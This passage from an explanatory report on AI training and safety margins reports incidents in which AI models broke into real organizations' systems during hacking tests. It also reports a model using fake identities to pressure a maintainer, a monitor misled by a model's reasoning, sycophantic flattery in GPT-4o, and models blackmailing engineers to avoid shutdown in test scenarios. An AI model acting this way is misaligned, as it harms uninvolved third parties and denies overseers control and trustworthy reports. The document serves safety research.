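More varied training might make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a separate analysis of a toy model,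 reaches the same hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare habit of reasoning about reward comes to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

The numbers from the previous example show how this could happen. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment and a strategy that works in all of them both start at 10%, with the same scoring advantage. After 24 rounds in that one environment, both reach 90%. If the developer spreads the 24 rounds over 24 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets one round and reaches 11.8%, while the general strategy benefits from all 24 and still reaches 90%.

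However, the prediction isn't specific to reward-seeking. Careful reasoning and finding out what the user wants also work in every environment. Which strategy gains most depends on how they score in situations where they differ, and there a flawed grader favors reward-seeking by definition. Variety is therefore safest when the graders are good, and riskiest when developers add environments faster than they can check them. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because the later stages had more training of every kind. A direct test would train some copies of a model on few environments and others on many, with equal computation, then compare their gaps.

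Testing a model in more varied settings is different from training it in them. With the invented documents, the late o3 model behaved differently in the two conditions (87% against 9%), a difference that ordinary tasks might not have shown. But a developer who then trains on such tests may no longer be able to tell the policies apart. Højmark and colleagues warn that this training could teach a reward-seeking model only what graders reward in those particular settings.

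## Cases from deployed systems

The most serious recent failures outside planned experiments began with a change in the models' surroundings rather than in the models themselves. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The incidents involved no customers, and Anthropic had turned off the classifiers that protect its released models.

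### A sandbox with an open connection

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and a target machine and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. In a sealed network, breaking in is acceptable because it is the purpose of the exercise. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the models connected to the internet. The same action could therefore be harmless or a real attack, depending on how the network was configured.

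The four incidents involved four models and seven runs. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it before the repository removed it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another third party's. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and has since added monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

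Other companies have had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

The Claude models had evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each network output the model had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read only about 1% of them that way. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and ignored the question for the rest. At one point it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but in the same passage it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

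The internal research model spent much longer considering whether the system was real and still got it wrong. It read 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model read 66% that way. Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic paused its run and asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission to be there. When asked who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

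The models received the relevant information and could interpret much of it correctly in isolation, but they didn't act on it during a task. These failures therefore differ from those of a policy that cannot observe the context it needs.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgment and identified two forms of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic added that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally, but 27% when told that its operators would not read the answer.

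### Replaying the runs with small edits

Anthropic then cut the transcripts at chosen points, edited them and let the models continue. This shows the margin more clearly than the incidents do, because the researchers could change one thing at a time. The table shows how often two of the models carried on after different edits.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Replays in which the model carried on |
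|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the exercise's limits, just before the next step | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, one turn earlier | 45% |
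| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 60% |

A short edit could stop either model almost completely, so one sentence was often enough to make the behavior acceptable. But an edit's length is a poor predictor of its effect. The company record had no effect on the behavior of Opus 4.7, which already treated the company as real, while the notice forbidding access contradicted its assumption that it had permission. Nearly all the activity after the notice was reading pages or data.

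Mythos 5 could also change its stated view without changing its behavior. Just before it committed to publishing the package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. A line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

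The internal research model did stop its attack when it recognized a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. But the stop may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never did when they inserted one that the internet was simulated.

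Being able to quit also made a difference. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a second misconfiguration kept the command from working. It tried seven more times. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a working way to quit without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A working command might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.6 incident.

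These percentages describe models that were well into a run. Anthropic notes that a replay keeps the earlier steps, so a model may continue partly because its transcript already contains harmful actions. The fading effect of the reminder fits this explanation, and it also means that the distance to acceptable behavior can grow during a task even if nobody changes the weights or the instructions.

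### The same model with internet access on purpose

In late July 2026, Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a test by the UK's AISI, which had deliberately given it internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the model tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had not told the models that such actions were off limits, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

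AISI researchers later replayed the attack in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When a further section told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

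This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the upload. The location of the text may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic put its statement in the output just before the model's next step, while AISI added its text to a summary of earlier work. The two groups also studied different attacks.

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between words and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models and found that six frequently attacked in situations where the same models, when asked, said that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

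### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of its tests had included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its standard tests.

The audits also failed to distinguish clearly between two candidate versions of the model. One was trained partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way. The other was trained without these tasks and penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it as Mythos 5.

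Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on a broader set of such tasks, starting from the same checkpoint midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2, Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the broader version about 2.8. This is the most direct evidence in these cases about neighboring policies, since both versions came from the same checkpoint and Anthropic had considered releasing either of two similar candidates. It doesn't establish that the other candidate would have avoided the incidents, and Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

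### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. Late on April 27 it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

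The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. That expectation is the only indication of the update's size, because OpenAI gave no figure for how much the weights or answers had changed.

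OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. The users' approval acted as a proxy reward, and it was higher for the worse model.

OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. Fortune (2025) reported another explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's hidden instructions before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed those instructions to reduce the flattery, so the differences may have been part of the fix.

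Most flattery is not catastrophic, so the episode counts as unacceptable behavior only under a broad definition. It is more serious because so many people were using ChatGPT, 500 million each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one user in a million, it would have harmed about 500 people in a week.

### Grok's instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions but not the underlying model. In its apology, xAI said that the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Its engineers removed parts of the instructions one at a time to find the cause. They blamed a few lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it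 was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI then removed the faulty code.

A few sentences in a prompt caused a large change in Grok's output. xAI did not say in its apology what tests the update had passed. A test that used only polite questions might have missed the problem, because Grok was copying the tone of the posts it answered.

### Counting the uneventful cases

All these cases came to light because something went wrong, so they show that a small change can cause a failure, but not how often this happens. If developers made 10,000 small changes in a year and one in 1,000 caused a public failure, the public would hear of ten incidents. It would also hear of ten if developers made a million changes and one in 100,000 caused a public failure.

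The cybersecurity tests are unusual because their operators published the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count for Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise, and AISI gives the totals for the others.

| Runs reviewed | Number of runs or transcripts | Runs with unauthorized actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
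| AISI's exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI's exercise, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic's first review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider review | About 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The shares differ so much mainly because the reviews cover different situations. Anthropic's wider review included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. AISI gave every model a hard hacking task and an open internet connection. In a later simulation by Anthropic, the only solution was out of scope and an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82% of the time in that simulation, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. The rate of harm depends on the situations a model faces, much as KataGo's failure rate depends on its opponents.

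The counts of failures may also be too low. The first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic's first review missed one of the four incidents. AISI discovered its case because a security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI then began checking about 40,000 older transcripts for behavior it had overlooked.

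Automated reviewers can miss failures too. One of Anthropic's monitors, designed to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Counts are scarcer for changes to released products. OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after launch. If the withdrawn update is one of the five, the failure rate is 20%, but with so few updates the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Each update also combined many smaller adjustments, and OpenAI did not say how many it had tested or rejected. OpenAI concluded that no launch is small, which is a sensible rule for deciding what to test. But estimating how often small updates cause harm would require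 the same records for updates that caused no trouble.

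## Training a model under constraints

In 2016, Christiano described a procedure for training a model that must never cause a catastrophe. The model acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the model observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the developer can show any transcript, real or invented, to a judge who decides whether it is catastrophic. A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the model made a terrible decision in a situation that people could reasonably expect it to handle. Once the model is acting in the world, there is no time to consult the judge.

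### Searching for catastrophes in advance

Before each real episode, the developer does the following:

1. Run the model in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, train the model on it and go back to step 1.
3. If none is catastrophic, let the model act.

The loop must end if the model is a competent learner and some policy it could learn never causes a catastrophe. Each catastrophe the search finds is a case where the model scored −1 and the catastrophe-free policy would have scored at least 0. A competent learner eventually matches the best catastrophe-free policy, so it can make only a limited number of these mistakes. Christiano puts the limit at the time the learner needs to learn that policy, plus the number of episodes.

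The length of the list of failures depends on how harmful and harmless cases are arranged. Suppose a model must answer or refuse requests at 1,024 positions on a line, with all the harmless requests to the left of some border and all the harmful ones to the right. There is one candidate policy for each possible border, about 1,024 in all. A simple learner does whatever the majority of the remaining candidates would do. Each time it makes a mistake, by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, it discards the candidates that were also wrong. These are at least half of those remaining, so it makes at most 10 mistakes.

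If harmful and harmless requests are mixed with no pattern, there are 2^1,024 candidates, and the learner may make a mistake at every one of the 1,024 positions. The policy also needs 1,024 bits of memory instead of 10. Christiano's bound therefore still holds under fine interleaving, but it is much larger, and the model needs more capacity to exclude the failures. A wide safety margin avoids both problems because the model can refuse every request in the mixed region, provided there is enough reward elsewhere.

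The assumption that a catastrophe-free policy exists is strong. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, some environment will produce a disaster whatever the model does. The judge therefore has to assess the model's decisions, which gets harder as models become more capable, because a harmful action may look innocent to a person. Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the model it judges.

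The bigger problem is step 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 words. The last pass has to cover all of them, since any untested prompt could lead to a catastrophe. Christiano replaces this exponential search with an adversary, a second model that plays the part of the environment. When the adversary produces a catastrophe, it gets a reward of +1, the model gets −1, and the count of games restarts from zero. After a set number of games in a row without a catastrophe, the model moves on to a real episode.

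This is adversarial training, and Christiano did not think it could work on its own. The bound still limits how many failures the adversary can find before the model learns to avoid them, but not how many the adversary misses. The Go programs described earlier had this problem. Retraining them stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat them.

### A filter against injuries in stories

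*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on a small language model at Redwood Research. It used any sentence in which a story character is injured as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated candidates for the fourth, and a classifier rejected candidates until it classified one as free of injuries.

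The researchers made the classifier as strict as they could without a noticeable loss of quality. It rejected any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%, which was more than half of the proposals. People comparing filtered and unfiltered sentences still preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The rate of injuries fell from 2.4% to about 0.003%. The second figure is an estimate based on only two missed injuries among 2,447, and the true rate could plausibly be more than twice as high.

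This is good evidence for Christiano's wide margin, at least on an easy task. A story can continue in so many harmless ways that rejecting most proposals barely lowers the story's quality. The filter reached this rate before any adversarial training.

Ziegler and colleagues then hired contractors to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful ones. They also built a tool that suggests replacement words to lower the classifier's score. One contractor produced a successful attack about every 20 minutes with the tool, compared with one in three and a half hours without it. After they added nearly 19,000 examples from these attacks to the training data, contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change.

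The final classifier was acceptable only in the tolerant sense, since a patient attacker could still fool it. But most of the examples that fooled it also fooled the earlier versions, so those failures were probably there from the start. If each repair had created new failures nearby, we would expect more examples that fooled only the final classifier.

Yang and colleagues describe several later methods that train language models against simulated disturbances inside the network. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal state during safety training so that its refusals become robust to disturbance. TAR and Booster simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data, and adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. These methods try to widen the margin around a model's weights, whereas Ziegler and colleagues tried to remove bad inputs. They can also use gradients instead of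 searching through words, which makes the search much faster but limits it to the kinds of disturbance the developer thought to simulate.

### Putting a price on harm

When harm is common enough to measure, a developer can put a price on it instead of hunting for failures one by one. In the Lagrangian method, training maximizes

J(π) − λ · [H(π) − δ],

where J is the average reward, H the harm rate, δ the limit and λ the price of harm. After each round the developer raises λ if the harm rate is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the rate is under the limit.

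This rule pushes the policy to the boundary. As long as the harm rate is under the limit, λ keeps falling and the penalty for harm shrinks, so the policy takes more of the harmful actions that earn reward. This stops only when λ reaches zero, in which case the limit doesn't matter, or when the harm rate equals the limit.

The earlier example has a safe action with a reward of 1, a harmful action with a reward of 2, and a 1% limit on harmful actions. The best policy always takes the harmful action when λ is below 1, because that action is worth more even after the penalty, and never takes it when λ is above 1. If the learner switches to the best policy in every round, λ rises by 0.99 in a harmful round and falls by 0.01 in a harmless one. λ therefore keeps crossing 1, and the policy is harmful in one round out of 100. The average meets the limit exactly, but a developer who stopped at a harmful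 round would release a policy that always does harm. Real training takes smaller steps and usually swings less, but the risk is still a reason to test the final policy rather than rely on averages from training.

A policy exactly at the limit also has no margin. If the boundary is smooth, about half of all tiny random changes to the policy will raise its harm rate and make it unacceptable. Developers can avoid this by training to a stricter limit than the one they need. Lowering the limit by a small amount reduces reward by about λ times that amount. Because acceptable policies in the tolerant sense form a convex set, each further cut of the same size reduces reward by at least as much as the one before.

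Part of the margin has to cover measurement error. With 10,000 test episodes and a true harm rate near 1%, the measured rate is typically off by about 0.1 percentage points, so a target of 0.7% leaves room for errors three times that size. The rest of the margin protects against later changes to the model, and how much it protects depends on how steeply the harm rate varies with the weights. If the rate can change by at most L per unit of distance in weights, a margin of m guarantees a distance of at least m/L to the boundary. For a model surrounded by Yudkowsky's squiggles, L would be enormous, and even a margin that greatly reduced performance would protect against only minute changes.

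Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much margin a learner needs when it has only an approximate model of its environment. Their algorithm draws many possible models of the environment and requires the policy to stay within a tightened limit in all of them. The limit must be stricter by

Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C / σ,

where ζ is the error of the most accurate model drawn, n is the number of variables that describe the state, T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the greatest harm possible in one step and σ is the size of the random noise in the environment.

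The length of the episode affects the required margin most. With ζ = 0.001, n = 4, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, an episode of 10 steps needs a margin of 2, out of a maximum possible harm of 10. An episode of 100 steps needs a margin of 200, which exceeds the maximum possible harm of 100, so no policy could qualify. A more accurate model would reduce the margin, but finding one requires more samples. The formula covers the worst case, and in their experiments Vignola and colleagues got safe policies with far fewer samples than their theory requires.

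Very rare harms cause a different problem for the Lagrangian method. If the harm rate is one in a million and each training batch has 1,000 episodes, about 999 batches out of 1,000 contain no harm. In those batches, the developer can't estimate H and no episode is penalized. For harms this rare, the developer has to search for failures deliberately, as in Christiano's search.

### Safe policies that caution cannot reach

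Both methods let the model misbehave during training, which is fine in a simulation but not for a robot that learns in a room full of people. A learner that must be safe throughout can start from a policy known to be safe and try slightly different ones as evidence shows that they are safe too. This works only if a path of safe policies leads to the best one.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the set of safe policies is generally disconnected, and that a learner could discover the separate pieces only by running policies that might be unsafe. Its results therefore cover only safe policies that can be reached from the known safe ones by a continuous path of safe policies. Vignola and colleagues make the same restriction.

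For example, the acceptable policies for the agent that had to get around an obstacle formed two separate pieces, one of policies that nearly always go left and one of policies that nearly always go right. If going right earns more reward, a cautious learner that starts on the left will never discover that. If unacceptable policies split the acceptable ones into thousands of small pieces, the learner could not leave the piece it started in.

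Vignola and colleagues note that the size of the margin affects these connections. Suppose two large regions of acceptable policies are joined by a narrow corridor where the harm rate is 0.8%. A learner with a limit of 1% can pass through, but one that tightens its limit to 0.5% for extra safety cannot. A wider margin can therefore reduce performance far more than λ implies, because it may cut the learner off from the best policies.

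A learner can avoid this barrier if its overseer tolerates some harm. If its current policy is below the limit, the learner can try a completely unknown policy in a small share of episodes, chosen at random, and stay within the limit even if the unknown policy always does harm. It doesn't have to pass through the policies in between. The barrier is therefore serious mainly for overseers who tolerate no harm, or for learners that cannot randomize between whole policies. Vignola and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues study deterministic policies, to which the barrier applies.

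Cautious learning works on modest tasks. In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm by Vignola and colleagues stayed within its limits throughout training, while a version that used a single average model of the environment exceeded them. The team also used a variant, trained beforehand on recorded drives, to drive a small remote-controlled race car around a stack of tires. Prajapat and colleagues tested their method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

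### A box of weights in which every policy is safe

A developer may want to train a safe policy for something new without losing its safety. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this by first proving that a whole region of weights is safe, then keeping the training inside that region.

First, they list every situation in which at least one action could lead straight to harm, and the safe actions available in each. Then they look for the largest box around the current weights, in which each weight may move up or down by its own fixed amount. They pass ranges of numbers through the network to prove a lower bound on the total probability of safe actions for every policy in the box. Finally, they train on the new task with an ordinary method and, after each step, move any weight that has left the box back to the edge.

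The bound must exceed M/(1 + M) in every dangerous situation, where M is the largest number of safe actions available in any of them. If M is 3, safe actions must have a total probability above 75%. The most probable safe action then has a probability above 25%, while all unsafe actions together have less than 25%. A policy that always takes its most probable action will therefore take a safe one.

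The proof requires a finite list of situations, a safe action in each, and a starting policy that passes the test. It also requires the deployed policy to always take its most probable action, because a policy that sampled its actions would sometimes take an unsafe one.

One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained a policy on one lake, retrained it on another with the holes in different places, and tested it again on the first. The table shows averages over ten runs on a 4 × 4 grid.

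| Retraining method | Dangerous squares on the first lake where the policy is safe | Safe episodes on the first lake | Success on the second lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing weights that mattered on the first lake | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Box of safe weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a second game, on a 5 × 5 grid, the constrained policy again earned as much reward on the new task as the unconstrained one. On larger versions of Frozen Lake, up to 8 × 8, it stayed perfectly safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task.

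These results show that a usable gap can exist. Each box is a region of weights in which every policy is acceptable in the strict sense, and the best policies for a new task can lie inside it. But the largest grid has only 64 squares, and nobody could list every dangerous situation a language model might face. The provable ranges also get looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box even if the true safe region stays the same size.

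### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

For language models, researchers have tried to keep fine-tuning away from unsafe weights without a proof. Yang and colleagues, whose measurements of the safety basin appear above, turned their picture of a narrow corridor into a training method called AsFT. They split each change to the weights into a part along the alignment direction (the direction of the model's safety training) and a part at right angles to it. They then add a penalty for the second part:

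loss = task loss + λ · ‖part at right angles‖².

Here λ is fixed, usually at 1, rather than adjusted as in the Lagrangian method. In one test, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned to sort news articles using 1,000 examples, 100 of which were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 17.6% of harmful requests. Adding the penalty reduced this to 4.0% without changing accuracy on the news task. Values of λ between 0.1 and 10 all worked, but accuracy began to fall above 10.

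The method may work for a simpler reason than the one Yang and colleagues give. In a space with so many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so the penalty may mostly limit how far the weights move overall. Their finding that penalizing movement along the alignment direction had no benefit fits both explanations, because that penalty would leave the model free to move in all the other directions.

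Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain the model's output instead of its weights. They compare a safety-trained model with the same model before that training, and pick the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) whose probability rose most in replies to harmful requests. "I", "cannot" and "assistant" are among the top ten. Their method, PACT, penalizes the model during fine-tuning if its probabilities for these tokens drift from those of the original safety-trained model, but leaves other tokens mostly free to change.

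They compared the two methods by fine-tuning four models on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful and the rest math problems. The table shows what share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, each model answered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.0% | 94.5% | 48.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 87.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
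| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 77.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 14.5% |

AsFT helped two of the models and had no effect on the other two. Yang and colleagues had reported only 6% unsafe answers for Gemma-2-9B, but they used a different task, a fifth as many examples and a different test. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. Still, if the corridor had the same shape in every model, the results should have been more consistent.

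PACT's success does not show that safety resides in 50 tokens, because most of the improvement came from changing what the model should imitate. In a test on the news task, constraining the whole vocabulary let 73% of harmful requests through. Restricting the constraint to the 50 tokens reduced this only to 69%, and weighting the tokens by importance brought it to 51.5%. Changing what the model should imitate brought it to 10.5%. The original model becomes less likely to refuse when it is given a harmful request followed by the beginning of a harmful answer, so Wang and colleagues mixed in the predictions it makes when the request is left out.

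Two other studies give reason to doubt that a model has a separate part that a developer could protect. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for finding a "safety region", a set of weights, neurons or layers that supposedly controls refusals. They applied each method to ten different sets of harmful requests. If the region is a real part of the model, each method should find the same region with all ten sets.

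One method did not work at all in an attempted reproduction. For methods that select individual weights or neurons, the ratio of components common to all ten regions to components in at least one was between 0.28 and 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ratio fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 when components that also matter for ordinary requests were excluded. A fourth method, which looks at the weights added by fine-tuning, reached only 0.01 on one model.

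These scores exaggerate the disagreement, because the measure becomes stricter with every added region. If each of ten regions shared 80% of its components with all the others and the remaining 20% were unique to it, the score would be 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or about 0.29, near the bottom of the range Li and colleagues found. The methods may therefore be finding many of the same components. But freezing one of these regions would leave some relevant weights free to change, and would also freeze many that the model needs for other work.

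In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in weight space that affect only safety. They took the changes that safety training had made to five models and extracted the most important directions. Restricting later training to these directions made both useful and harmful training more effective than restricting it to random directions did. They then fine-tuned models on a mixture of math problems and harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change that lay along the same directions. Harmfulness and math ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced math ability more than removing random ones did, with no extra gain in safety.

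This is compatible with the finding that only a few directions matter for refusals and that one safe example can restore them, if those few directions also matter for other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only flat subspaces, so a curved region could still separate safety from usefulness. Their results, like those of Li and colleagues, aren't evidence of fine interleaving, because a smooth boundary at an angle to all the directions they tested would produce the same pattern. In practice, developers can't yet protect a model's safety by shielding part of its weights from change, even if the model has a comfortable margin.

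### Patching cases and teaching reasons

All these methods depend on how training on one failure affects others. Yudkowsky has long argued that blocking particular bad behaviors will not work, because the model will switch to something similar that nobody has blocked. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues more generally that if a system judges X to be the best action and its designer adds a penalty that excludes X, the next-best option may be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the system probably tried X because X earned a high reward, so close variations are likely to earn nearly as much.

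For example, suppose each policy is a point, and a policy at distance x from some center has a reward of 1 − x²/10 and does harm whenever x is less than 1. The best policy is at the center, so the designer bans everything within 0.1 of it. The best remaining policies are at the edge of the ban, with a reward of 0.999, and are still harmful. If the designer keeps adding bans of this size, covering the harmful region takes at least 10 of them in one dimension and at least 10 billion in ten dimensions. A designer who understood the problem could instead use a single rule that bans every policy with x less than 1, which would leave a best policy that is harmless and has a reward of 0.9.

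In the example, the harmful policies form one solid block, and the bans fail because each removes only a small piece of it, so the argument does not depend on fine interleaving. Claude Mythos 5 behaved similarly in Anthropic's replays. After a line in its transcript stopped it from uploading a malicious package by one route, it sometimes looked for another.

The argument assumes that the model treats each ban literally. A model that learns why the first behavior was wrong might avoid the whole block after a few examples, as the majority learner did with its single border. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

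According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behavior reduced the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasoning behind the same responses reduced it to 3%. The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma, rather than facing one itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens that closely imitated the test. Training on cases like the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits, as one would expect of patches if Yudkowsky's argument is right.

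Anthropic reports, in a summary quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this evaluation, while Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The perfect scores cover only one family of scenarios, which Anthropic had already published. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, both newer than Haiku 4.5, still broke into real organizations' systems, so learning not to blackmail apparently did not prevent other kinds of misbehavior.

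Kutasov and colleagues show that some ways of training generalize better than others, but even the best may not generalize far enough. One could test this by training one copy of a model on reasons and another on cases, setting the same adversary against both, and counting how many rounds of Christiano's loop each needs before the adversary stops finding failures.

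## Verifying that a model is acceptable

Someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, however it was trained. The easiest evidence to collect is a long run of tests without a failure.

### What a clean test record shows

If a model fails on each use independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n clean tests a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, that bound is about 3 in a million, and a model that failed at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses.

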